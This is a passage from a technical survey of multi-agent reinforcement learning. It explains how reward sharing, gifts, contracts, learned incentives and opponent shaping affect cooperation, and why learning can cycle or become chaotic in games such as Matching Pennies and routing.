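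The estimator doesn't measure how large a favour is, because it divides by the range of outcomes the partner could have caused. Suppose a partner can only raise an agent's expected return from 10 to 10.01, and the agent expects it to do so half the time. If the partner does, the formula gives it half of the agent's reward for a favour worth 0.01. A selfish partner could exploit this by doing small favours unpredictably. Kong and colleagues did not test partners that try to manipulate the estimate.

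A partner with different goals is less of a problem for LASE than for the punishing rules. In Cleanup, a LASE agent gives the explorer an undeserved gift if the explorer sometimes helps by accident, and no gift if the explorer gets in the way. The agent doesn't stop cleaning to punish the explorer in either case.

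## Paying other agents and shaping what they learn

A LASE agent shares its reward according to a fixed formula. A selfish agent can also add to another agent's reward when it expects to gain more from the other's response than it gives away.

### Gifts

Gifting gives every agent the option of handing over some of its reward along with each ordinary action. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, study the version in which the giver loses exactly what the others receive. If agent i gives gᵢ, the gifts change its reward by

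−gᵢ + [1/(N − 1)] Σⱼ≠ᵢ gⱼ

In a single-round game, everyone chooses at the same moment, so a gift can't depend on what the recipient does and only lowers the giver's reward. Wang and colleagues prove that when players don't randomise, nobody gives anything in equilibrium, and the equilibria are otherwise the same as in the game without gifts. Such gifts therefore can't make cooperation stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stag Hunt already has a good equilibrium, and gifts made during learning can affect whether the players reach it.

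Wang and colleagues' main version of the Stag Hunt gives each player 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging, and −6 for hunting alone. Hunting is the better choice only if the partner hunts with probability above 7/8. They followed the exact policy gradient from many starting policies. When players could give gifts of 10, more of these policies led to joint hunting, and larger gifts generally increased the effect.

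Their explanation is that a gift lowers the recipient's risk from hunting. But the recipient gets the same gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift can't change which choice is better. In these calculations, the effect must come from the cost of giving. A policy gradient pushes each action up or down by

probability of the action × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose both players hunt with probability 0.7 and add a gift half the time. Leaving aside gifts received, hunting is worth −0.4 and foraging 1, and giving lowers a player's average to about −5. Hunting without a gift has probability 0.35 and is worth 4.58 more than the average, so it gets a push of 0.35 × 4.58 = 1.6. Foraging without a gift gets 0.15 × 5.98 = 0.9. If the players could not give, the pushes would be −0.3 for hunting and 0.3 for foraging. As players learn to stop giving, they favour whichever of hunting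 and foraging they already choose more often. As a result, some players keep hunting who would have given it up if they could not give.

Wang and colleagues also trained agents with deep Q-networks, a form of Q-learning that uses neural networks. The table shows how many of 1,024 pairs ended up hunting together.

| Reward for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0% | 19.0% |
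| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |

Gifts helped when agents lost a lot of reward by hunting alone, but did slight harm otherwise, perhaps because the extra actions made exploration harder. Even with gifts, more than three quarters of the pairs failed to hunt together. Among groups of four at the middle level of risk, gifts raised the success rate only from 5.1% to 7.4%.

### How much must change hands

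A payment can do more if it depends on what the other agent does. Suppose a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma must pay t to a cooperator, and that payments cancel if both defect. Against a cooperator, defecting now gives 5 − t and cooperating gives 3, so cooperating is better if t is above 2. Against a defector, cooperating gives t and defecting gives 1, so cooperating is better if t is above 1. Any payment above 2 therefore makes cooperation better whatever the other player does.

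| Own choice, other's choice | No payment | Defector pays 2 | Defector pays 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| cooperate, defect | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| defect, cooperate | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both players cooperate, no reward changes hands. The prospect of having to pay is enough.

Exchanging shares of reward has the same effect. If each player keeps 60% of its reward, which is the self-interest level of this game, a lone defector gives the other player 40% of its reward of 5, or 2. If the players split all rewards equally, the defector gives up 2.5.

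The players still have to agree to the exchange, and learning agents might not. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023), two agents chose in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma whether to pool their rewards, and the rewards were pooled only if both agreed. The agents learned to defect and not to share. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets more by keeping its reward than by pooling it, and it can defect and refuse to pool in the same round.

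Agents learned to cooperate when they could trade lasting shares in each other's rewards. Both had to agree to make or reverse a trade, so neither could withdraw just before defecting. When they traded shares in blocks of 50%, they first drifted into mutual defection and recovered slowly. With blocks of 10%, holding about 40% of their own rewards and 60% of the other's seemed to keep them cooperating.

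### Contracts

In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), agents commit to reward transfers through explicit contracts. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract, a rule that transfers reward between agents based on the state and their actions. It can also include a transfer on signing. Any agent can veto the contract. If all accept, the transfers happen automatically, but the agents remain free to choose any action.

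Christoffersen and colleagues' main theorem is that every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total reward if a single agent proposes the contract, every agent observes the full state, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state onward, which rules out empty threats.

The proof starts from the veto. Another agent j will sign only if it expects at least Vⱼ, its return without a contract. If W is the highest possible total, the proposer can therefore get at most

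W − Σⱼ Vⱼ

The proposer can reach this limit with a contract that heavily fines any departure from the best joint plan and collects the remaining gains as signing payments. Since the Vⱼ are fixed, a selfish proposer does best by maximizing the total.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, W is 6 and the partner would get 1 from mutual defection without a contract, so the proposer can keep 5. For example, it could propose a fine of 2.5 for defecting and charge the partner 2 to sign, which leaves the partner with the same 1. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this can be unfair and suggest limiting the size of transfers, though this may reduce the total. Letting several agents make proposals is not a simple solution, because the theorem then fails. An agent may use one contract to steer the game toward states where it can demand more for signing the next.

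Contracts can also help when agents' rewards differ greatly. In a traffic game called Emergency Merge, an ambulance loses 100 for every step it is delayed, while the cars ahead of it lose only 1. Letting the ambulance pass is best for the group but makes the cars worse off, so they have no reason to do it without payment. Under a contract, the ambulance can compensate them and still gain.

In the experiments, the researchers chose the type of contract for each game and the agents learned the amount. In Cleanup, the other agents paid up to 0.2 for each piece of waste an agent removed. In Harvest, an agent paid a fine of up to 10 for eating an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby. Agents trained with ordinary PPO reached the optimum in the Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of two, four and eight, but did badly in the larger versions of Cleanup. They had to judge contracts before they had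 learned how to act under them.

Christoffersen and colleagues split training into two phases. The agents first play under randomly chosen contracts and learn what each contract is worth to them. They then keep their way of playing fixed while they learn which contracts to propose and accept. In Cleanup, Harvest and Emergency Merge, this method almost always matched or beat a single controller trained to maximise the total reward. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who had so much space that they hardly got in each other's way.

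### Learning what to pay

An agent may not know in advance which of another agent's actions to reward. Trial and error is a poor way to find out, because a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with a method called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), in which the agent giving rewards calculates how they change what the recipient learns.

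Each LIO agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that takes the agent's observation and the others' actions and outputs a payment to each of them. Let ψ be the parameters of agent i's incentive function and θⱼ those of recipient j's policy. The recipient learns from its environmental reward plus any payments, so its expected return Vⱼ depends on ψ. After an episode, it updates its policy:

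θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + η ∇_θⱼ Vⱼ(θ, ψ)

where η is the step size. The agents then play another episode with their new policies. The payer wants to know how its own environmental return Vᵢ in this second episode depends on what it paid in the first. By the chain rule,

∇_ψ Vᵢ = Σⱼ (∂θ̂ⱼ/∂ψ)ᵀ ∇_θ̂ⱼ Vᵢ

The first factor is the effect of the payments on the recipient's new policy, and the second is the effect of that policy on the payer. Both can be estimated from experience. The policy gradient for j is a sum of terms ∇ log πⱼ(aₜ) Gₜ, where Gₜ is the return that follows action aₜ. The payments enter only through Gₜ, so the first factor is

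η Σₜ ∇ log πⱼ(aₜ) (∇_ψ Gₜ)ᵀ

The second factor is an ordinary policy gradient for j's new policy, calculated with the payer's rewards instead of j's.

The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a simple example. Suppose the payer cooperates with probability p and the recipient with probability q. The payer gives c when the recipient cooperates and d when it defects. Cooperating then earns the recipient 3p + c on average, and defecting earns 1 + 4p + d, so its update is

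q̂ = q + η(c − d − 1 − p)

The payer's own expected reward rises by 4 − p for each unit increase in q̂, so its gradient is η(4 − p) with respect to c and −η(4 − p) with respect to d. The payer therefore keeps raising c, the payment for cooperation, and lowering d, the payment for defection. Once c − d exceeds 1 + p, the recipient starts to cooperate more. Yang and colleagues use a similar calculation to prove that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

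The calculation ignores the cost of the payments. LIO's full objective subtracts the total paid, multiplied by a cost weight, but this weight was 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup. If the weight is too large, the agent stops paying before it can learn what its payments achieve. The cost does not affect the agent's ordinary policy, which learns only from environmental rewards and the payments it receives.

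If only one player can pay and it counts the full cost of its payments, its best plan is to defect and pay the other player to cooperate. The recipient needs just over 1 to cooperate with a defector and just over 2 to cooperate with a cooperator. After paying, the payer keeps almost 4 if it defects, compared with less than 1 if it cooperates. When the payer defects, the recipient ends up with a little over 1. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the learner came to cooperate while the LIO agent defected.

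Yang and colleagues also introduced Escape Room. In its two-player version, one agent pulling the lever can open the door, and pairs of LIO agents came close to the best total reward of 9. In the three-player version, two agents must pull the lever, and LIO agents came close to the best total of 8. Ordinary learners got a negative total. Learners that could give rewards as an extra action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs.

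In Cleanup, one of two LIO agents cleaned the river, while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they ate many more apples than selfish or inequity-averse agents, and almost as many as agents under a single controller. For much of training, the apple-eating agent gave larger rewards for successful cleaning than for shots of the cleaning beam that missed the waste. Later it also rewarded misses, probably because the cleaner had stopped missing and no longer gave it examples to learn from.

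To calculate the recipient's update, a LIO agent must know the recipient's observations, actions and rewards, and must know that the recipient learns by policy gradient. It doesn't need direct access to the recipient's policy. In one version, each agent estimated the other's policy from its behaviour and used the estimate to simulate the update. These agents also solved Escape Room, but more slowly.

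### Shaping without payments

Opponent shaping can also work through an agent's ordinary actions. This approach began with *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), by Foerster, Chen and colleagues, usually known as LOLA. The derivation is almost the same as for LIO, except that the agent's own policy θ₁ takes the place of the incentive function. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) sets out, a LOLA agent evaluates its policy against the opponent as it will be after one more step of learning. In terms of rewards, it maximises

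V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇_θ₂ V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

The opponent's step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, so the gradient has two parts:

∇_θ₁ V₁ + (∂Δθ₂/∂θ₁)ᵀ ∇_θ₂ V₁

An independent learner uses only the first part. The second part rewards the agent for behaviour that will teach the opponent something that benefits the agent.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, this doesn't help, because the agent can't make its action depend on the opponent's. In the repeated game it can. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability x after the opponent has cooperated and y after it has defected, while the opponent cooperates with probability q in every round. By cooperating now, the opponent gives up 1 + p, where p is the probability that the agent cooperates in this round. But it raises the chance that the agent will cooperate next time by x − y, which is worth 4 − q to the opponent. Its gain from cooperating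 is therefore

γ(x − y)(4 − q) − (1 + p)

The LOLA term pushes x up and y down, since both changes lead the opponent to learn to cooperate. At x = 1 and y = 0, the agent plays tit-for-tat. If both players are already cooperating, the opponent then gains 3γ − 2 by continuing to cooperate, which is positive when γ is above two thirds. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, although each was maximising only its own reward.

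A LOLA agent must know or estimate the opponent's policy, rewards and learning rule. It also assumes the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. This can drive the pair away from outcomes that would otherwise be stable.

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) describes agents called Reciprocators, which make no assumptions about how their partner learns. They see the full state and everyone's actions and rewards. A Reciprocator measures one player's influence on the other by the same comparison with expected behaviour as LASE, but without dividing by the range of outcomes. It keeps a running balance, adding the partner's influence on itself and subtracting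 its own influence on the partner. At each step, it gets an additional reward equal to the previous step's balance times its current influence on the partner, so it gains by helping a partner that has helped it and by harming one that has harmed it.

Suppose a Reciprocator cooperates, and its partner also cooperates after being expected to do so half the time. Using only immediate rewards, the partner's influence is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If the Reciprocator's own action was fully expected, the balance becomes 1.5. In the next round, suppose the partner cooperates again and the Reciprocator is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperating would raise the partner's reward by 1.5 compared with the average, and defecting would lower it by 1.5, so the Reciprocator's additional reward is 2.25 or −2.25. The difference of 4.5 is greater than the 2 it could gain by defecting. The example requires a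 common unit of reward because the balance subtracts an effect on one agent's reward from an effect on another's.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, a Reciprocator averaged −1.03 and the ordinary learner it played averaged −1.06, while two ordinary learners playing each other averaged −1.98. In Coins, pairs of Reciprocators earned about 8 each per 32 steps, compared with about 2 reported for LOLA agents that had to estimate the opponent's policy. Reciprocators were also hard to exploit. Even an opponent that had practised shaping over many training runs averaged −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06.

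As with LASE, a reliable cooperator eventually earns no credit. When Zhou and colleagues trained a Reciprocator with an ordinary learner on sampled games, the Reciprocator began to defect once its partner's cooperation became predictable. The partner then defected more, which made its behaviour less predictable, so the additional reward mattered again. Both returned to cooperating, and the cycle repeated.

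Meulemans and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, use policies that take in long histories showing how other agents' behaviour changes as they learn, so an agent doesn't have to differentiate through any agent's learning update. The trained agents cooperated in standard social dilemmas, including one that requires coordination over many steps.

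### Keeping payments in proportion

A payment that is large enough can become too small if the rewards are scaled up. If all rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma become ten times as large, the game is strategically the same, but a defector would have to pay 20 instead of 2. LIO has a related problem because its incentive function has a fixed maximum, which was 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, propose a method called DRIVE, in which agents exchange differences between their rewards. If an agent does at least as well as its critic predicted, it sends its reward u to its neighbours. A neighbour with an average reward of ū in the current stage of training replies with

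Δ = ū − u

With two agents, the sender adds Δ to its reward and the neighbour subtracts Δ from its own. With more than two agents, each agent uses the lowest of the differences, so a defector loses reward according to the neighbour it has exploited most.

Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector reports 5 and the cooperator's average is 0, so Δ is −5. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 5. Cooperating now earns more than defecting, both against a cooperator (3 rather than 0) and against a defector (5 rather than 1). Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies Δ by ten, while adding the same constant to every reward leaves Δ unchanged.

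The complete swap requires repeated exploitation. If the players have been cooperating and one defects for the first time, the other's average is still about 3, so Δ is −2 and the defector gets 3, the same as for cooperating.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve, using 20 runs for each setting. They changed the rewards during training in four ways, including a gradual increase to five times their original size and a decay to about 2% of it. Cooperation under DRIVE hardly changed, apart from brief dips when one of the changes made all rewards nearly zero. LIO remained stable in Coins with four agents but cooperated much less in the other games. MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value, usually deteriorated too, sometimes below the level of ordinary selfish learners.

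The guarantee applies only if the same change affects everyone's rewards. Suppose only the second player's rewards become ten times as large and both players cooperate, so that the first player's current and average rewards are both 3 and the second's are both 30. DRIVE treats the difference of 27 as a sign of exploitation. If both players send their rewards, each of the two exchanges moves 27 from the second player to the first, which leaves the second with 30 − 54 = −24. After mutual defection, the same calculation leaves the second player with −8, so that player would prefer both to defect. DRIVE therefore suits agents whose reward functions are similar and change scale together, but not agents whose rewards have different scales.

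The method also depends on honest replies. If both players earn 3 and one falsely reports an average of −7, Δ is −10, so the liar ends up with 13 and the other player with −7. Altmann and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest random audits as one possible defence.

### When the payments stop

The recipient of a payment faces a different danger. A selfish payer wants to pay as little as it can, and if the recipient has formed a stable habit, the payer may find that it can stop paying. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measures the harm to an agent as

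max(0, G_alone − G_paid)

G_alone is the agent's return when all agents learn from their own rewards, and G_paid is its return, including payments, when they can pay one another.

Chelărescu tested this with two agents in Escape Room. In the original game, agents learning alone both rush to the closed door and lose 1. An unpaid lever-puller also loses 1, so the measure would show no exploitation. Chelărescu therefore lowered the reward at the door from 10 to 1.1. Agents learning alone then stayed where they were and earned 0. With LIO, one agent learned to pull the lever and the other collected the reward at the door. The payments then stopped, but the first agent kept pulling the lever and ended with less than the 0 it would have earned if the agents had never been able to pay each other.

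The agent that pulls the lever loses 1 and the agent that uses the door gains 1.1, so only a payment between 1 and 1.1 leaves both at least as well off as staying put. If the payer lowers its payment below 1, its partner would do better to stay put. A partner that kept learning and exploring should eventually notice this, but Chelărescu points out that it can get stuck in the habit of pulling the lever.

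In Cleanup, the payer ended up worse off instead. The apple collector, which paid the cleaner, ended with −60 and the cleaner with about 100, payments included, while two agents learning alone earned 5 each. The total was four times as high as when they learned alone. If the cleaner ate no apples, the collector must have eaten 40 and paid out 100, and a payment between 5 and 35 would have left both better off than learning alone. But whenever the collector tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped cooperating.

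The tiny cost weight in LIO probably explains the overspending. With a weight of 0.0001, giving away 100 units of reward lowers the objective that determines payments by only 0.01. Yang and colleagues measured success by the rewards from the environment, which don't show whether the payer earned enough to cover its payments.

### Refusal, funding and enforcement

LIO recipients can't refuse a payment, so Chelărescu gave them an action that discards it. The payer still loses the reward it offered, which was meant to teach it to offer enough. In the modified Escape Room, this stopped both the exploitation and the cooperation, and both agents ended up at the start with a reward of 0. Refusing payments doesn't quite address the problem, because the lever-puller lost reward by working without payment and could prevent that only by refusing to work. It would need to anticipate how accepting a payment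 will change its own behaviour. Chelărescu proposes giving the recipient the same kind of calculation that LIO gives the payer, but has not tested it. Refusal also can't protect a payer that offers too much.

Making payers fund their own gifts addresses the overspending. Chelărescu's earlier review reports that Lupu and Precup, who introduced gifting, had the most success when they subtracted each gift from the giver's reward. A payer that loses what it gives has no reason to spend 100 to gain 40. But it has more reason to stop paying once its partner has learned to work without payment, so self-funding alone makes the first danger worse.

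An enforceable contract protects both agents from loss if they correctly estimate their returns with and without it, because neither will sign a contract that makes it worse off. A contract that pays 1.05 for each pull of the lever would leave each agent with 0.05, and the payer could not cancel it after its partner had learned the job. But a contract doesn't guarantee a fair split, since the proposer can offer a payment of just over 1 and keep almost all of the gain. Contracts also require someone to verify the work and enforce the payment, which the environment did in the experiments of Christoffersen and colleagues.

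Outside a simulator, payments also have to be something the recipient values. LIO adds a number directly to the recipient's reward, so even the explorer in Cleanup that has no use for apples would respond to it, but real apples wouldn't motivate that explorer. However, different tastes can reduce what the payer gives up. The red forager gives up less by paying the blue forager with a blue berry than with a red one, and the blue forager gains more.

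## Cooperation and instability in mixed populations

Payments and opponent shaping work best when an agent can predict how another will learn. But when rewards conflict, even two simple learners may never converge, because every adjustment by one gives the other a reason to adjust.

### Circling in Matching Pennies

Let p and q be the probabilities that the matcher and its opponent choose heads, and let x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1. At the equilibrium, where both players choose heads half the time, x and y are zero. The matcher's expected reward is xy and the opponent's is −xy. If both follow the gradient of their own reward with step size η, then after each step

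x′ = x + ηy and y′ = y − ηx

Suppose both players start out favouring heads. The opponent wants a mismatch, so it shifts toward tails. Once it favours tails, the matcher follows, and the opponent then has a reason to return to heads. Squaring and adding the two equations gives

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The players would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance if their steps were infinitely small, but with finite steps the distance grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) per step. If η = 0.1, it grows by 0.5% per step and about 37% per lap. Players who start at a distance of 0.1 reach a distance of 1 after about 460 steps, and one of them soon chooses the same side every time. Smaller steps slow the spiral, and steps that shrink fast enough can keep it bounded, but no choice of η brings the players closer to the equilibrium.

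Concern for each other doesn't end the circling either, unless both players weight their own and the other's rewards equally. If both have a prosocial weight of α, their objectives are (1 − 2α)xy and −(1 − 2α)xy, so η(1 − 2α) replaces η in the equations. At α = 0.25, the players circle half as fast. At α = 0.5, they stop wherever they are, and above 0.5 they circle in the opposite direction. If only the matcher has a weight above 0.5, both players want a mismatch, so they settle on one and the matcher loses 1 in every round.

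Opponent shaping can bring the players to the equilibrium. The LOLA term for the matcher is −ηx, because leaning toward heads teaches the opponent to play tails. This term pulls x toward zero, and the opponent's term does the same to y. If both players use LOLA with the same η below 1, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √(1 − η² + η⁴), which is less than 1.

Circling does not always reduce the players' rewards. With tiny steps, x, y and xy all average zero over a lap, so neither player does worse on average than at the equilibrium. But circling makes behaviour hard to predict. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* studies the set of states that learners can keep returning to. This set tends to be large when incentives are strongly opposed, as in Matching Pennies, and small when they are strongly aligned.

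People can get into cycles too. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, Frey and Goldstone (2013) had groups play a game similar to Rock-Paper-Scissors that rewards a player for thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. Reasoning about other people's reasoning produced stable cycles in this game, although some economists had argued that it would bring players to an equilibrium.

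### Random games between conflict and agreement

Most games mix conflict and agreement. Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied the range from one to the other by generating random two-player games. They drew the payoffs from a normal distribution and set the correlation Γ between the two players' payoffs for the same outcome. Zizzo used this correlation to measure harmony. The game is zero-sum when Γ = −1, and the players' payoffs are unrelated when Γ = 0 and identical when Γ = 1.

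In the simulations, each player had 50 possible moves. It kept a score Qᵢ for every move i and updated it by

Qᵢ ← (1 − f) Qᵢ + the expected reward of move i against the other player's current strategy

Here f is the player's forgetting rate. The player then chose each move with probability proportional to exp(βQᵢ), so a larger β made it respond more strongly to the scores. Using expected rewards removed the noise of individual rounds, so any irregular behaviour came from the learning itself.

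Galla and Farmer found three kinds of result:

| Memory and payoffs | Typical result |
|---|---|
| short memory, strongly opposed payoffs | both strategies settle at a single fixed point |
| long memory, positively correlated payoffs | strategies settle at one of very many fixed points, depending on where they start |
| long memory, unrelated or moderately opposed payoffs | strategies cycle or become chaotic |

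In a chaotic game, the strategies never settle or repeat, and tiny differences at the start grow until the later course of play is unpredictable. A move could be popular for a while and then almost disappear, with its probability falling as low as 10⁻⁷². The players' total payoff alternated between quiet periods and rapid change. The motion was most complicated when players had long memories and Γ was around −0.6, so partial conflict was harder to learn than complete conflict. Galla and Farmer say they do not understand why.

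Forgetting stabilises learning because it pulls players back toward choosing all moves equally. Setting the new score equal to the old one shows that, at a fixed point, each move has probability proportional to

exp[(β/f) × its expected reward]

This is the quantal response equilibrium that Villin and Dimitrakakis assumed, with β/f as the measure of rationality. Players with short memories therefore settle partly because they respond weakly to rewards, and they may settle some distance from a Nash equilibrium.

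More players make convergence less likely. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated where learning stops converging to a single fixed point in games with very many moves. When players' payoffs are unrelated, convergence with p players requires f/β, scaled for the number of moves, to be at least √((p − 1)e), where e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.6 for two players and 4.9 for ten. At the same forgetting rate, ten players therefore settle reliably only if they respond to rewards about a third as strongly as two would. Any amount of forgetting ensures convergence in two-player zero-sum games, but zero-sum games with three or more players can be chaotic when players forget slowly.

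These results describe typical large games, and Γ alone doesn't determine what happens in a particular small game. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a correlation of −0.69, close to the value that produced the most complicated motion, but independent learners readily settle on defection.

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, found that best reply cycles predicted when six well-known learning algorithms would fail to converge. In such a cycle, players who keep switching to their best reply to the other's last move return to where they began. Matching Pennies has a best reply cycle, while the Prisoner's Dilemma does not. These cycles were dominant in complicated, competitive games.

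### Fast learners with aligned interests

Agents can also fail to settle when they have no serious conflict. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) studied a very large population choosing between two roads, each slower the more people use it. The drivers' incentives are strongly aligned, because anyone who switches to the faster road brings traffic closer to the equilibrium, which also has the lowest total delay.

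Let b be the share of drivers on the first road at which both roads are equally slow, and let x̄ be the current share. Driver i takes the first road with probability xᵢ and updates it to

xᵢ / [xᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) exp(aᵢ(x̄ − b))]

The learning rate aᵢ determines how strongly driver i reacts. Suppose b = 0.6 and all drivers start with x = 0.7. With a = 5, the share on the first road goes from 70% to 59% and then 60%. With a = 20, it goes from 70% to 24%, then almost 100%, then 13%, because the drivers all shift away from the crowded road at once and crowd the other one. If all drivers are alike, the equilibrium is stable only when ab(1 − b) is less than 2, which here means a must be below about 8.3.

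Earlier studies had shown that populations of identical drivers can become chaotic in this way. Bielawski and colleagues proved that chaos also occurs when drivers have different learning rates and starting habits, if they learn fast enough and the two roads have different delay functions.

Even during chaos, the average share on each road over time converges to its equilibrium value. But the drivers still suffer longer delays. In suitable units, the total delay is

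b(1 − b) + (x̄ − b)²

If traffic on the first road alternates between 30% and 90%, it averages 60%, but total delay is 0.33 instead of 0.24. Unlike the circling in Matching Pennies, this instability makes the population worse off. Slower learning would remove the instability without changing the reward functions.

### Computing equilibria from everyone's rewards

Instead of waiting for behaviour to settle, an agent that sees everyone's rewards could calculate an equilibrium and learn from that. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, describe an agent that keeps a Q-function for every agent, each covering the whole joint action **a**. In each state, these Q-values form the payoff table of a small game, known as a stage game. The agent finds a Nash equilibrium of the game at the next state s′ and updates every agent's values by

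Qᵢ(s, **a**) ← (1 − η) Qᵢ(s, **a**) + η [rᵢ + γ Nashᵢ(s′)]

where Nashᵢ(s′) is agent i's expected payoff in that equilibrium. Ordinary Q-learning has a maximum in its place.

Using an equilibrium payoff instead of a maximum in the learning target makes convergence much harder to guarantee. A small error in the estimates can change an equilibrium payoff by a large amount, whereas it changes a maximum by no more than the largest error. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3, mutual defection 1, defecting against a cooperator 3.01, and cooperating against a defector 0. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, worth 1. If the estimate of 3.01 falls by 0.02 to 2.99, mutual cooperation also becomes an equilibrium, and an agent that selects it raises its target from 1 to 3.

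The convergence proof rules out such jumps by restricting the stage games. Either every stage game that arises during learning has an outcome that gives all agents their highest possible payoff, or every one has a saddle point, and the agents must use these equilibria in their updates. A saddle point is an equilibrium at which no agent loses if another departs from it, as in a zero-sum game. The first condition amounts to full alignment and the second to full opposition. The proof for the original 1998 version of the method was incomplete even with restrictions. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gives a counterexample to one of its steps and strengthens the assumptions.

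Nash-Q can converge even when the conditions that guarantee convergence don't hold. Hu and Wellman tested it on two grid games, both of which violated the conditions during learning. It always converged in the first game, which had a single set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which had three. In both games, agents were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path with Nash-Q than with ordinary Q-learning.

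Littman (2001) made the assumption explicit in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*. The learner is told whether the other agent is a friend or a foe, so it no longer needs to see that agent's rewards. With a friend, it uses the highest Q-value over all joint actions, which assumes the friend will do whatever is best for the learner. With a foe, it uses the payoff it can guarantee against the most harmful response. Both updates converge, but the values can be wrong if the label is wrong. The table shows the value of each of the three small games to a player under each label.

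| Game | Friend | Foe | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 2 | 4 or 2 |
| Matching Pennies (matcher) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that treats the other as a friend expects to defect while the other cooperates, so two such players each expect a payoff of 5 and get 1. A player that treats the other as a foe expects the correct payoff but always defects. In the Stag Hunt, treating the other player as a friend leads to hunting, and treating it as a foe leads to foraging.

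Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) surveyed this line of research and criticised its "unclarity about the problem or problems being addressed". Convergence to an equilibrium is a doubtful goal when the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Guarantees for independent learners also still mostly cover the two extremes, zero-sum and identical-interest games. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) gives agents a fast critic and a slow one and shows that the agents can converge to equilibrium using only their own payoffs, but its results are for those two kinds of game.

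### Caring about another agent's satisfaction

The altruistic agents in earlier sections cared about others' environmental rewards. A designer might instead let each agent care about the other's total satisfaction, which includes the other's own concern for it. With a weight of a on the other's satisfaction, two agents have

u₁ = r₁ + a·u₂ and u₂ = r₂ + a·u₁

Each satisfaction now depends on the other, so one agent's pleasure increases the other's, which increases the first agent's again. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

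u₁ = (r₁ + a·r₂) / (1 − a²)

The economist Theodore Bergstrom analysed systems of this kind in 1999. As a approaches 1, u₁ can grow without limit even if the rewards stay the same. If both agents earn 3, each has a satisfaction of 6 at a = 0.5, 30 at a = 0.9 and 300 at a = 0.99. At a = 1 there is generally no solution. Above 1, the formula gives two agents who both earn 3 a negative satisfaction. If they instead kept updating their satisfaction from each other's, it would grow forever.

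For a between 0 and 1, the feedback changes the size of the numbers more than the agents' choices. An agent weights its own reward and the other's in the ratio 1 to a, which is equivalent to a prosocial weight of a/(1 + a). When a is above two thirds, cooperation is therefore the better choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the other player does. The prosocial weight is always below one half, so an agent that cares about satisfaction in this way never values the other's reward more than its own.

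Dividing the rewards into their common part C and conflicting part D shows where the growth comes from:

u₁ = C/(1 − a) + D/(1 + a)

At a = 0.9, the common part grows to ten times its original size, while the conflicting part shrinks to about half. For a gradient learner, multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying the step size by ten. Agents with very strong mutual concern can therefore overshoot like the fast-learning drivers, even though they agree on almost everything. Errors grow too, so an agent that overestimates both rewards by 0.1 overestimates its satisfaction by 1.

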